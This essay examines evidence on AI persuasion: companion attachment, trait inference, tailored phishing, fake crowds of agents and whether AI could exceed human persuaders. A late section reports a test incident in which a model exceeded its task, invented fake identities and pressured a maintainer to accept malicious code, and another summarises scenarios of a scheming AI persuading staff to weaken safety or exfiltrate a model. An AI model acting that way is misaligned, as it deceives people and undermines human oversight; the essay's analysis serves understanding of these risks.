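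OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that would be 560,000 and 1.2 million people. But about one person in 300 worldwide has schizophrenia, so many people with delusions would use ChatGPT even if it had never made anyone worse.

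Prior vulnerability clearly matters, but it is hard to say how much. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, in about one conversation in 300, and users in those conversations were more likely to adopt false beliefs or act against their own values. But severe vulnerability is rare, so it may not account for most cases. Even if distorted beliefs were 50 times as common in those conversations as in all others, those conversations would account for only about 14% of the cases. Less severe vulnerability could account for many of the rest.

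Such outcomes were more closely associated with treating the AI as an authority and being attached to it than with vulnerability, which suggests that the relationship contributes. But a single AI rated all of these from the same transcript, and a user who describes being followed by spies will look vulnerable because of the delusion. A better study would measure people's mental health before they started using a chatbot.

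### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024 as a general assistant, not a companion. In April 2025 it withdrew an update to the model days after releasing it because the new version flattered users too much. OpenAI later said that an added training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed to the flattery.

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without notice. Many users protested online. Some wrote that they had lost a friend or partner, while others missed its writing style or had built their work around it. OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers within days. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. It removed the model in February despite another campaign.

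Nobody seems to have planned this attachment. OpenAI was trying to replace GPT-4o, and the model did not organise the protest. Hundreds of millions of people had used a warm and agreeable assistant, and a small share of them cared enough to campaign for it. Like a radio preacher's following, GPT-4o's is evidence of wide reach more than of great power over the typical user.

Users of smaller apps have reacted similarly. Nguyen and colleagues cite research in which some users reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping after the companion app Soulmate closed. Unlike a controlling group, the company was making users leave when they wanted to stay.

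### Commercial design and the aims of a model

A company that sells subscriptions or advertising has a reason to keep people talking. One woman in Chen and Hiniker's study had an AI boyfriend that blocked her when they argued. Winning him back used up her free messages, and then she had to pay for more. Differences between the apps De Freitas and colleagues tested also suggest that design matters. Flourish, which had no manipulative goodbyes, belongs to a public benefit corporation and had no advertisements or paid extras.

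Companies may also produce clinging behaviour without asking for it. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) offers several causes as hypotheses to test, including commercial incentives, training to maximise engagement and training data in which people behave the same way. A model trained on many love stories can write "please don't leave" because a lover in a story would, with no aim of keeping the user.

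None of these studies shows a model trying to make someone dependent for purposes of its own. To show that, researchers would need to find a model trying to keep users even when its instructions, assigned character and training all favoured letting them leave. The difference matters for the remedy because a company can rewrite an app's instructions if they cause the behaviour, but a model with its own purposes might behave well only while somebody was checking.

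### What an app cannot take away

Users of an AI companion can close the app. The companion can't lock them in or take their passports, it doesn't own their homes or pay their wages, and it has no members to follow them if they leave. Six of the 16 relationships in Chen and Hiniker's study had already ended, and the woman whose companion threatened suicide needed no help to leave.

People can also resist a chatbot while they keep using it. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026), 22 adults talked for a month with a companion called Day, whose goals for each conversation the researchers at first kept secret. Some participants felt pushed when Day kept asking about their feelings. They could give it a minimal answer, tease it or leave, and they controlled when a chat began and ended.

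One reply is that a companion app could keep users from leaving through constant availability and memory rather than physical confinement. A user who leaves loses the companion and what it remembers, but the app can do little else to make leaving painful. It can make staying more attractive, though, and life without it may get worse if the user lets friendships lapse. Someone who has confided in a companion for two years may have nobody else who knows what those years were like.

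The evidence supports a weak version of this reply. One man in Chen and Hiniker's study wanted to leave the app Kindroid but kept going back because his companions seemed so lifelike. A woman felt her companion genuinely cared about her because it brought up small details she had mentioned long before. Memory and availability seem to help keep some people attached. But no study here shows that they produce anything like the obedience at Jonestown, or even the unpaid work that most respondents to the British survey of controlling groups had done.

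An AI companion could have more power over someone if it also managed their bank account, calendar and email. It could then delay a payment or leave a friend's message unanswered. The companions in these studies had no such access, and people who granted it could still revoke it if they noticed what was happening and knew how.

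## Can an AI pick its targets and fake a crowd?

Screening and social proof can work even when the persuader, like a companion app, has little hold over someone who wants to leave. Con men befriended travellers on trains to find out how much money they had, then took them to a betting shop full of accomplices. An AI can screen people by reading what they have posted online, and it can fake a crowd by posting comments under as many invented names as it has accounts.

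### What people give away in writing

Language models can often work out facts that a writer never stated. *Beyond PII* (2025) lists location, age, income and sex among the traits that models infer from text. It also reports that software for hiding personal details offers little protection against indirect clues, such as a landmark that gives away the writer's city.

In 2023 Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich gave GPT-4 the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked it to guess traits such as age, occupation, income and place of birth. Its first guess was right about 85% of the time. But the correct answers came from people who read the same comments, so the test covered only traits a human reader could infer. GPT-4 would presumably be less accurate for people who reveal less.

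Models do worse with weaker clues. *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025) tested whether Google's Gemini could describe people from the ads they had seen. It picked the right age bracket 41% of the time, compared with 21% for always guessing the most common bracket, and it was poor at guessing income. Income matters a lot to scammers, but they can ask about it in conversation.

Even if a model can infer people's traits, it may not be able to predict who will comply. It may infer that a man is 34 and teaches in Leeds, but that doesn't show whether he would join a high-demand group. It would be more useful to know that he had recently divorced, had moved to a new city or had paid a scammer before. People write about divorces and moves online, so a model could look for them, but none of these studies tested whether a model can predict who will comply.

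Even a mediocre prediction could help an AI pick its targets. Suppose one person in a hundred would comply with some request, and a model picks out 85% of those people but also 15% of everyone else. From a million people, it would select 8,500 who would comply and 148,500 who wouldn't. About 5% of those selected would comply, five times the share in the population.

Screening targets would be valuable to a persuader who has to pay for each conversation. AI makes screening cheaper, but it also reduces the need for it. Herley's model of email fraud implies that a persuader has little reason to leave anyone out if conversations cost almost nothing.

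### Choosing whom to approach and what to say

Screening is choosing who receives a message, and tailoring is changing the message to suit the recipient. Their effects can be very different, though people often treat them as a single power called "targeting". A persuader who has time for 10,000 conversations and normally wins over 5% of people would win over 500. Tailoring that made each conversation 5% more effective would raise the total to 525. Finding a group in which 20% of people are receptive would raise it to 2,000 with the same message.

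Tailoring can realistically make a political message about 5% more persuasive. In experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, personal information added less than half a point to persuasive effects of roughly ten points. In an earlier study, Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts showed 8,587 people political messages written by GPT-4, and those tailored to the reader's background and politics were not detectably more persuasive than the others.

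Some evidence suggests that personal information does help. Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 Americans debate either a human or GPT-4. When GPT-4 knew some facts about its opponent, the odds that the opponent moved towards its side were about 81% higher than in debates between humans. Without those facts, GPT-4's advantage could easily have been due to chance. But this was a much smaller experiment, and a difference in statistical significance between the two results doesn't show that personal information made GPT-4 more persuasive.

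A covert experiment on Reddit tested tailored arguments outside the laboratory. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) describes how researchers at the University of Zurich ran 34 AI accounts on a forum where people invite others to change their minds. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the accounts posted more than 1,500 comments without disclosing that they were AI. The AI tailored some comments to the gender, age, ethnicity and politics it had inferred from a user's past posts. In the researchers' unpublished draft, users said about 18% of the tailored comments had changed their view, compared with about 17% of the generic ones.

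### Why tailoring works better in phishing

A phishing email poses as a message from someone trustworthy to get the reader to click a link or reveal a password, and spear phishing tailors that email to its recipient. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues searched the web for the email addresses of about 7,700 people and had a language model write to each of them using what turned up. These emails got almost three times as many clicks as generic phishing. They cost almost nothing to produce, according to BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary by one of the institutes involved.

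Tripling a low click rate can still leave it low. If 2% of people click on a generic email, 6% would click on a tailored one.

AI has caught up with human experts at this task, at least in small tests. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), 30% to 44% of recipients clicked on emails written by GPT, compared with 69% to 79% for emails that followed an expert set of rules. Schneier on Security's *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026) reports a later test with 101 people:

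| Who wrote the email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Control | 12% |
| Human experts | 54% |
| AI alone | 54% |
| AI with human help | 56% |

With about 25 people in each group, the true gap between AI and the experts could be more than 20 percentage points in either direction. The experts also didn't fully tailor their emails. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), an earlier version of the study, says the experts described a project broad enough to interest researchers in many fields. AI's clearer advantage is cost. The study's researchers estimated that automation made large campaigns up to 50 times as profitable.

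In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) studied which details about a target make phishing emails more persuasive. They asked 180 American workers about their jobs and had GPT-4o write phishing emails using varying amounts of this information. When an email mentioned only the workplace, participants said they would click 32% of the time. This rose to 43% when GPT-4o also had their name, their duties, a coworker and a shared project. Participants knew every email was fake, so the figures show only what they thought they would do.

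Wrong details could also make an email less convincing. One email asked for lesson plans from someone whose job didn't involve any, and other participants noticed that their employer would have phoned or used a chat app instead of emailing. An AI that guesses wrongly about a target can therefore do worse than one that includes no personal details.

These results fit with the small gains in political persuasion because personal details have different effects in the two cases. A stranger would be unlikely to know the name of your current project, so an email that mentions it seems to come from a colleague, and the detail misleads you about the sender. But when an AI argues for a tax cut, knowing that you are 52 and live in Kent gives it no new reason why the tax should be lower. A high click rate doesn't show that the model has found words that suit the reader's personality.

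### Several agents with one opinion

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to compare the lengths of lines after several accomplices had given the same wrong answer. The right answer was obvious, yet participants went along with the group on 37% of trials on average. Researchers have recently tested whether a group of AI agents can produce similar conformity.

Song, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, had 94 people discuss social issues with one, three or five agents, which presented the same arguments in each case. When the agents disagreed with a participant, three agents moved opinion towards their side by 0.51 points on a six-point scale, while a single agent moved it 0.16 points the other way. The difference equals about 13 points on a 0–100 scale, though with some 30 people in each group it could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 22.

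Five agents were no more persuasive than three. More people felt pressure to agree with five, and some apparently reacted by holding more firmly to their own views. One participant likened the agents to a high-school clique. Participants didn't think a view was better informed because several agents shared it. Song and colleagues suggest that people see AI agents as drawing on the same data, so their agreement would just be repetition.

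The single agent in this experiment had no persuasive effect on average, whereas the AI that beat the debaters moved people by more than ten points on its own. A crowd may add less to an argument that is already strong.

The effect is larger for questions with a right answer. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, asked people in Japan to predict facts about strangers, such as whether a defendant would reoffend. Participants gave an answer, saw advice from one or more AI advisers and could then change their answer. Each adviser was a simple statistical model that was right 70% of the time, and GPT-4o wrote the explanation for its advice. The table shows how often people who started with the right answer kept it when all or most of the advice was wrong.

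| Prediction | One adviser | Three advisers, all wrong | Three advisers, one of them right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 49% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 73% | 42% | 75% |
| Wanting a second date | 56% | 32% | 65% |

People kept their correct answers roughly two to three times as often when one adviser dissented as when all three agreed on a wrong answer. A system that writes every voice in a crowd can leave the dissenter out, whereas Jim Jones's followers had to shout one down. But Tsuchiya and Baba didn't choose when the advisers would agree, and the cases that misled all three may have been more confusing for people too, which would exaggerate the effect of unanimity.

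The way a crowd forms also matters. In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, Lee and Lee (2026) put each of 127 people in a group chat with three AI agents. On factual questions, participants' opinions changed roughly 0.7 to 1.1 standard deviations more when all three agents opposed them from the start than when the agents came to oppose them one at a time. However, that measure counts movement in either direction, and the difference in movement in a single direction fell just short of statistical significance. When agents sounded scripted, participants often suspected a coordinated campaign and kept their views.

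People may also be persuaded by watching somebody else get persuaded, which is how shills in a big store con influenced the victim. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) cites an experiment in which seeing a robot persuade another agent changed people's preferences more than hearing from the robot directly.

In most of these experiments, people knew they were dealing with machines. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) found that people resist adopting expressions they think came from an AI, even as pressure to conform moves them towards the group. A crowd that passed for human would avoid that resistance and might have more influence, though it might still have very little. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026), 391 people read three comments from their peers on each of three topics, including universal basic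 income, and their views hardly changed.

### Fake people in real discussions

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, warn that groups of AI agents could join online communities and fake consensus there. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) distinguishes such a swarm from a set of invented personas that human operators still direct. The agents in a swarm keep their identities over time, adapt to how people respond and pursue a shared goal partly on their own. Schroeder and colleagues describe the danger without measuring it, and they say its eventual impact isn't settled.

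AI can already write comments that pass for human. Users of the Reddit forum argued with the Zurich accounts for four months, and the moderators learned of the experiment only after it had ended. But those accounts argued separately, so their success is weak evidence of what a crowd could do.

Known influence operations have mostly reached few people. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had disrupted five covert campaigns from Russia, China, Iran and Israel that used its models to write posts and comments. None got past the second level on a six-level scale of reach. Many more people saw an earlier Russian campaign, run by hand on Twitter during the 2016 American election. But Gregory Eady and colleagues found that 1% of users accounted for 70% of exposures and that exposure was concentrated among strong Republicans. They detected no effect on attitudes or votes.

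Investigators know only about the operations they caught, and the most convincing ones may still be running. The known campaigns also predate AI agents that can manage an account for weeks without help. Still, they show that the main difficulty was getting real people to see the posts rather than producing them, since fake accounts that follow only each other can post all day without reaching anyone real.

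### A model that invented its own supporters

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing several models on a cybersecurity challenge. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how one of them, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, went beyond the test and tried to get malicious code into a real open-source software project. The model created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer, one of the people who decide which changes to accept, to approve the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

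Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone. Its task was hard, and in some runs an error in the instructions made the task look impossible by legitimate means. AISI had also left internet access on and switched off safeguards that the public versions have. Unsanctioned actions occurred in 10 of the 122 runs, and Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, without good grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

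The incident shows that a model can come up with the idea of faking social proof by itself and carry it out. It is poor evidence of persuasive power, because the fake supporters failed to persuade their only target.

### What a fake crowd lacks

A fake crowd needs accounts, and platforms can make these harder to get. Phone checks alone do little to prevent fake accounts. Researchers at the University of Cambridge reported in 2025 that getting a fake account through a phone check cost about $0.26 on average in the United States and almost $5 in Japan. At the American price, verifying 50 accounts would cost $13. Scam operations pay $70 to $100 for each convincing identity, so 50 would cost $3,500 to $5,000. Requiring government identification would raise the price further, but it would also shut out real people who have good reasons to stay anonymous.

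Large groups are also easier to catch than single accounts. If each of 50 accounts has a 5% chance of detection in a month, the platform has a 92% chance of catching at least one, and shared habits or connections can then lead it to the others. Software can sometimes detect AI-written comments that readers miss. In *How Large Language Models play humans in online conversations* (2025), people couldn't tell GPT-4's political comments from real ones by reading them, but a statistical comparison of their content separated the two groups well. Reddit said it had detected many of the Zurich accounts.

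Even if nobody detects a fake crowd, it still has to get people's attention. Participants in Francia and colleagues' study were suspicious of senders they had never heard from and of messages that came through an unexpected channel. Unlike a con man's victim in a betting shop, someone who meets a fake crowd online can close the page and ask a friend.

The friend also has a reputation, which helped Mormons convert people they knew, but fifty strangers who joined a website last week don't have one, however well they write.

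Patient work can build a reputation, though. From 2021 somebody using the name Jia Tan did useful work on XZ Utils, a free program that many computers rely on. Other accounts, probably fake, complained that its overworked maintainer was too slow and pressed him to accept help. He gave Jia Tan a share of control, and in early 2024 Jia Tan added a hidden way to break into computers that used the program. An engineer discovered it within weeks, after noticing that logins took about half a second too long. The deception took more than two years, and its operators were apparently human. They spent much of that time on real work that an AI could do cheaply.

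## Does the existence of great human persuaders show that far greater ones are possible?

Scott Alexander uses an absolute-zero analogy to put the burden of proof on anyone who thinks the best persuader on record marks the limit. He is right that a record isn't a limit. The best human persuader reflects the range of human brains and lives, just as the coldest day in Athens reflected the local weather. If persuasive talent follows a bell curve, the best of a billion people is about 6.0 standard deviations above average, and the best of a hundred billion is only about 6.7. Even a far longer history would therefore barely have raised the record, and we still couldn't infer anything from it about what a different kind of mind could do.

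But the analogy doesn't tell us how far away the limit is. Absolute zero is about 500 degrees Fahrenheit below the coldest temperature that Alexander imagines Socrates guessing. The gap between the best human persuaders and the limit of persuasion could be similarly large, or it could be small. Some tasks leave more room above human ability than others. Computers beat every human at chess, but a careful child can always draw against a computer at noughts and crosses.

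Followers have given human persuaders everything they owned and, in some cases, their lives, so an AI could hardly get more out of a single devoted follower. It could only do better by winning over more people, winning them faster, or succeeding with people who would refuse any human. Alexander's analogy leaves room for a higher average effect, and the experiments with debaters and canvassers have since found one in typed conversations. The analogy gives no particular support to near-universal success, which would require persuasion to have almost no limit, rather than just a higher one.

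### Is persuasion more like chess or noughts and crosses?

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, an AI safety researcher, argues that persuasion has a low skill ceiling, meaning that a perfect persuader would do little better than a good one. He thinks high ceilings are rare and mostly occur in formal systems with clear rules, objective measures of success and little noise, such as chess and mathematics. Persuasion, by contrast, involves unpredictable people who resist. He says sales staff need some skill, but beyond a fairly low bar their success depends mainly on finding the right audience and making many attempts.

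He also points out that famous politicians rose to power only once or twice, and that nobody has done it repeatedly in different political environments. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because hardly any politician gets to try in a second country, whereas a chess master plays thousands of games. In the discussion that followed, someone cited Lyndon Johnson, who won over fellow senators again and again before he became president, as an example of extraordinary political talent. Johnson had many attempts, but as Senate majority leader he could also hand out committee seats, so some of his successes were trades.

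How much chance affects a conversation is a separate question from how persuasive anyone could be. Chance makes skill hard to see in a single conversation, but the effects of skill add up over many. If one way of asking for a donation works on 10% of people and another works on 12%, nobody could tell them apart after ten conversations, but after a million the better one would have brought in about 20,000 more donors.

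Noise makes it hard to learn which approach works better. To have a good chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 10% and 12%, a persuader would need about 3,800 conversations with each version, or 7,600 in all. The professional canvassers who competed against AI had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers, enough to test one such improvement. A system with a million conversations a day could test about 130 a day. If this is why human persuaders level off, they have stopped well short of what is possible, and an AI could keep improving.

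That only works where success can be seen quickly, as with a donation. A recruiter who wants members for life has to wait years to see whether they stay, and by then the public may have changed, as it seems to have done between the 2018 and 2020 American elections.

Others in the discussion accepted that there is a low ceiling on how persuasive mass messages can be, but not on persuasion tailored to individuals. People leave a lot of information about themselves online, and their wishes often conflict. A man may want both to save money and to impress his neighbours, and a salesman who knows this can sell him a car by mentioning the neighbours. This is plausible, though personal information has so far added very little to AI's political persuasiveness. Another reply was that intelligence helps in almost every field, even among the most able people. One objection was that the correlation between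 intelligence and success varies by field, and that extra intelligence brings rapidly diminishing returns where outcomes are hard to predict.

Gietelink Oldenziel argues convincingly against a persuader who succeeds with nearly everyone, since people's resistance would have to disappear. His argument is weak against a persuader with a modestly higher average effect. It hardly counts against one who reaches more people, because he thinks persuaders succeed through ordinary skill and many attempts.

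### Styles that depend on the speaker

The "convex hull" argument works only if one system can use whichever human style suits each listener, and some styles may not transfer. A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* observes that different words persuade depending on whether they come from a big, frightening man, a small child or an AI. The commenter's best example is Daryl Davis, a black musician who befriended members of the Ku Klux Klan, some of whom then left it. They had to reconcile their beliefs with their liking for a black man. An AI could write every sentence Davis spoke without having that effect.

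An AI could lie about who it was, as workers in scam compounds do. This works until the listener wants to meet. The AI could then recruit a suitable human to go, as another commenter suggests, but it would have to persuade that person first.

The speaker seems to matter much less when persuasion rests on argument. *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* (Dolan, 2025) reports an experiment in which an AI changed people's beliefs equally whether they thought it was a machine or a person. So a single system can probably combine the styles of a lawyer, a teacher and a well-informed friend, though this result doesn't show that it could match Davis's.

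Combining styles to suit each listener can also make it harder to build a movement. Hugo Mercier, a French cognitive scientist, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that a message made for one person is hard to pass on because its arguments may not appeal to anyone else. Suppose a public speech wins over 100 people, and each convert, including the new ones, wins over half a person on average. The speech ends up with 200 followers. If private pitches win over 150 people who can't pass them on, the total stays at 150. Listeners who compare notes may also find that the AI has promised them opposite things.

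The convex hull argument therefore supports a higher average effect in private conversation. It supports near-universal success only if almost everyone can be persuaded by some style and the AI can use that style, and nobody has shown either.

### How much can words do?

However clever a persuader is, it can only use the channel it has, and Bryan Caplan's ten fatal words would be an extreme case of this limit. *Levels of superpersuasion* compares this to chess, where a program far better than any human would still lose to a mediocre player if it had only half its pieces. The essay sets out five levels of superpersuasion, and its writer would be surprised by anything above level 4a.

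| Level | What the AI could do | Sense of "superhuman" |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Subhuman | Persuade less well than a reasonably good salesman | None |
| 2. Ordinary human | Match the best salesman at a local car dealer | None |
| 3. Charismatic leader | Match the most persuasive people in history and give someone a new cause to live for | None |
| 4a. Super-numerous or super-personalised leader | Do the same to a great many people, choosing what suits each | Greater reach |
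| 4b. Truly hypnotic | Get people to do some things they would never normally do, by means that seem incomprehensible | Higher average effect |
| 5. Arbitrary behavioural control | Make people do anything their bodies can do | Near-universal success |

The levels combine abilities that can occur separately. AI has beaten experts on average in typed debates, which doesn't fit any of the first three levels, but nobody has seen it inspire the devotion described in level 3.

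The case for level 5 starts from the fact that any action follows from some state of the brain. If the right words could produce that state, the person would act. Similarly, attackers can force an artificial neural network to give a particular wrong output by making small changes to a picture or a text. But the most reliable attacks use the network's internal numbers or a very large number of trial inputs. A persuader has no copy of the listener's brain and can't reset the listener after a failed attempt. *Levels of superpersuasion* adds that two computers can display identical screens while running different operating systems, so an attack that works on one fails on the other. Two people who give the same answers in conversation may differ just as much in how their brains work.

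An AI that simulated the listener, as Zvi Mowshowitz's imagined AI does, would get round some of this. A rough simulation might predict which of two arguments a person will prefer, but it is far harder to predict that a particular sentence will make her sell her house. Small errors would also build up with every exchange, as they do in a weather forecast.

Caplan's example also allows much less communication than is usual. In the contests with debaters, AI wrote 294 words per reply over about six and a half exchanges, or about 1,900 words per conversation. One such conversation a day for a year would total about 700,000 words. Someone whom no ten words could sway can still change greatly over a year of daily conversation, as many converts have.

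A text-only AI has less to offer than a human, since it can't provide a ride in a fast car, a job or an in-person romance. But it can give good advice. Someone who has followed a chatbot's advice on taxes and on a sore knee, and found it right both times, has good reason to listen to it again. People have role-played conversations in which a human pretends to be an AI talking its way out of confinement, but both players know that nothing real can escape.

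Some researchers use "superhuman persuasion" in its strongest sense. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) describes an extreme case in which a system could reliably convince most people of any viewpoint within one conversation. Any contact with such a system would be dangerous by default, so a company would have to keep it apart from nearly all its staff. It is sensible to plan for that precaution, but no human has come close to this ability, so human cases don't prove that it can exist.

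### Did evolution already find the limit?

Another commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* thinks AI will surpass humans at mathematics long before it surpasses them at persuasion. The commenter argues that our ancestors' survival and reproduction depended on persuading others and hardly at all on mathematics, so natural selection should have left less room for improvement in persuasion. But the commenter also doubts this conclusion, because language models already argue rather well.

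Natural selection can improve a skill only within the body's limits. It acted on human running for millions of years, yet an ordinary car is still faster than any human. Human persuaders likewise have to think, remember and speak with one brain, and AI's lead over the debaters came largely from producing more information in the same time. Our ancestors also had no need to argue with strangers about tax policy by text. The evolutionary argument is more convincing for skills that people have practiced a great deal, such as calming an angry friend face to face.

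Selection also acted on listeners. Mercier argues that communication lasts only if both sides benefit on average, because listeners who mostly lost by listening would have evolved to stop. He rejects the idea of an arms race between persuaders and listeners that began with gullible listeners. Chimpanzees usually ignore a human who points to where something is, because they have little reason to trust others. Humans could safely accept far more information because they became able to check it. In these checks, which Mercier calls open vigilance, people compare a message with what they already believe, weigh the arguments and consider whether the speaker is competent and means them well.

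On this view, most attempts at mass persuasion fail, and the bigger danger is that people reject things that are true. The low yields of cults and scams fit this view well. In the interview, Mercier agreed that AI may never be much more persuasive than the most persuasive humans. He thinks the main limit is attention. He said that even if an AI wrote a more persuasive book than any human author, five people would read it, and they would probably already have strong views.

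Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* of Mercier's *Not Born Yesterday* accepts that people resist new ideas by default but argues that Mercier underestimates self-interested manipulation and deception. The big store con is a good example of what he may be missing, because its victims did check what they were told, but only against evidence that con men had staged.

According to Mercier's *How Good Are We At Evaluating Communicated Information?* (2021), people reject messages that clash with their beliefs unless the source has earned their trust or offers good arguments. These exceptions matter even more for AI, because a chatbot that someone has relied on for a year may well have earned trust, and producing arguments is what language models do best. Listeners also can't check 37 claims in 14 minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the feeling of having learned a lot was as closely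 associated with false claims as with true ones.

Mercier thought that the philosopher Peter Singer would be far more persuasive if he could talk to each of his readers, but he couldn't see how to do this on a large scale, because people don't have the time. Stafford argues in *Language models are persuasive* that the real novelty of these models is the number of conversations they can hold. They persuade as people do, by citing evidence and making arguments, but they can talk to as many people as are willing. Hundreds of millions of people already give a chatbot their attention every week, usually to get help with something else, though most would notice if it started arguing about an unrelated topic such as immigration.

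Distrust could still protect people. Mercier expects that people who learn how easily they can be fooled will mostly stop changing their minds. There is little sign of this so far, since labelling a message as AI-written has not made it less persuasive in experiments.

Open vigilance is a good reason to doubt that any persuader could succeed with nearly everyone, and to expect little from AI that merely posts more articles. It is a much weaker reason to doubt that AI could have a higher average effect in conversation, where it can answer objections as they come up. Mercier himself notes that many individuals, not only younger generations, came to support gay marriage over about 40 years. Public opinion can therefore change a great deal, but this change took decades of talk among friends and relatives, and no single persuader was responsible.

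### What held human persuaders back

Even if AI never became more persuasive than a good human in any one conversation, it would still be free of many limits that human persuaders faced.

| Limit on humans | How far AI removes it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| One body | One system can talk in many places at once | It needs human help to meet anybody in person |
| Limited hours | Almost completely | The listener's hours are still limited |
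| Scarce talent | A company can copy its best model as often as its computers allow | Every copy has the same weaknesses |
| Cost per target | The cost of a conversation falls to very little | Accounts, advertising and access still cost money |
| Exposure | A new name costs little, so a caught persuader can start again | Companies can keep and search records of every conversation |
| Death | A model doesn't age | Its owner can withdraw it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o |

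In hours of conversation alone, an AI system could far exceed any human persuader. A person who held 14-minute conversations for ten hours a day, 250 days a year, would have about 430,000 of them in 40 years. A system talking to a million people at once would exceed that total in its first round of conversations.

AI models can also be copied, which avoids the difficulty of training other persuaders. A gifted preacher can train disciples, but most of them will be worse at preaching, and some will leave to start rival churches. Copies of a model perform alike. This also helps defenders, because anyone who learns to recognise one copy can recognise the others, whereas the police had to catch each con man separately.

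These differences strongly support the claim that AI could reach more people than a human persuader, even without examples like Hubbard and Hitler. That claim requires only an AI about as persuasive as a competent human, and AI has passed that point in text. The differences support a larger average effect only indirectly, where extra hours let the AI spend longer with each person. But Hackenburg and colleagues note that platforms can restrict reach by requiring people to verify who they are, and that for mass persuasion the number of people who see a message can matter more than how persuasive it is.

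### A few well-placed people

The upper limit on persuasion might not matter much if an AI needed to persuade only a handful of people. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* grew out of an argument with a friend who held that there is "mostly an efficient market for power". In an efficient market, easy profits disappear because many traders are looking for them. The friend thought that when someone tries to gain power, others similarly notice and resist. On this view, a society adapts to such attempts, unlike a computer, which can be hacked suddenly.

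The essay replies that revolutions are common and that this market has failed before when political geniuses faced a crisis. Lenin failed for years until a war gave him his chance, and an AI could wait for its chance too. The essay identifies the heads of AI companies as the most obvious first targets, because they expect AI to turn out well and are fond of what they have built. Whoever controlled such a company through its head would control models that write much of the world's software and talk to almost a billion people.

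A scam that fails with 99.9% of people is no threat to most of them, but that low success rate is less reassuring when a persuader needs one particular person's signature. Persuading a particular person is also harder, because con men succeeded by dropping anyone who looked difficult, and an AI that must win over a named executive can't do that. The essay cites people who became deluded after long talks with chatbots as evidence that humans are easy to manipulate, but those people in effect selected themselves from a pool of hundreds of millions.

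Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026), in *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, describe five scenarios of this kind inside AI companies. An AI persuades a chief executive to relax safety standards, a research director to drop a promising safety programme, an engineer to accept flawed code, a security engineer to smuggle out a model, or an analyst to suppress warnings. Eight researchers then estimated how much a scheming AI, one that secretly pursues its own aims, would raise the chance of the bad decision compared with an AI that wasn't scheming. Their estimates averaged roughly 20 to 30 percentage points but varied widely. For the flawed code, one researcher put the increase below five points, expecting automated monitors to catch the flaw. Others put it above 30, including one who expected engineers to trust an assistant that is usually right.

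These figures are guesses by a few specialists, and Levy and colleagues present them as a reason to run experiments. The specialists disagreed partly because they were answering different questions. The low estimates often assumed working safeguards, and the high ones assumed that the AI had got past them. A clumsy attempt could even lower the risk by making the target suspicious. Levy and colleagues describe only one real case, in which humans refused a July 2026 attempt to get malicious code into an open-source project.

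The friend's point about pushback also applies inside a company, where the rules matter a lot. Suppose ten employees can each approve a dangerous change, and an AI has a 5% chance of persuading any one of them. If one approval is enough and the AI tries all ten, it has about a 40% chance of success. But if each person it approaches has a 30% chance of reporting the attempt, there is a 97% chance that at least one of them does. If the change needs approval from two particular people, the AI's chance of success falls to 0.25%.

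An AI could therefore do great harm without superhuman persuasion in any of the three senses, if one person's mistake is enough. Pushback also takes time, and an AI might need only one quick decision. The 0.25% figure holds only if the two reviewers judge independently. If both ask the same AI to explain the change before they approve it, the second approval may add very little protection.
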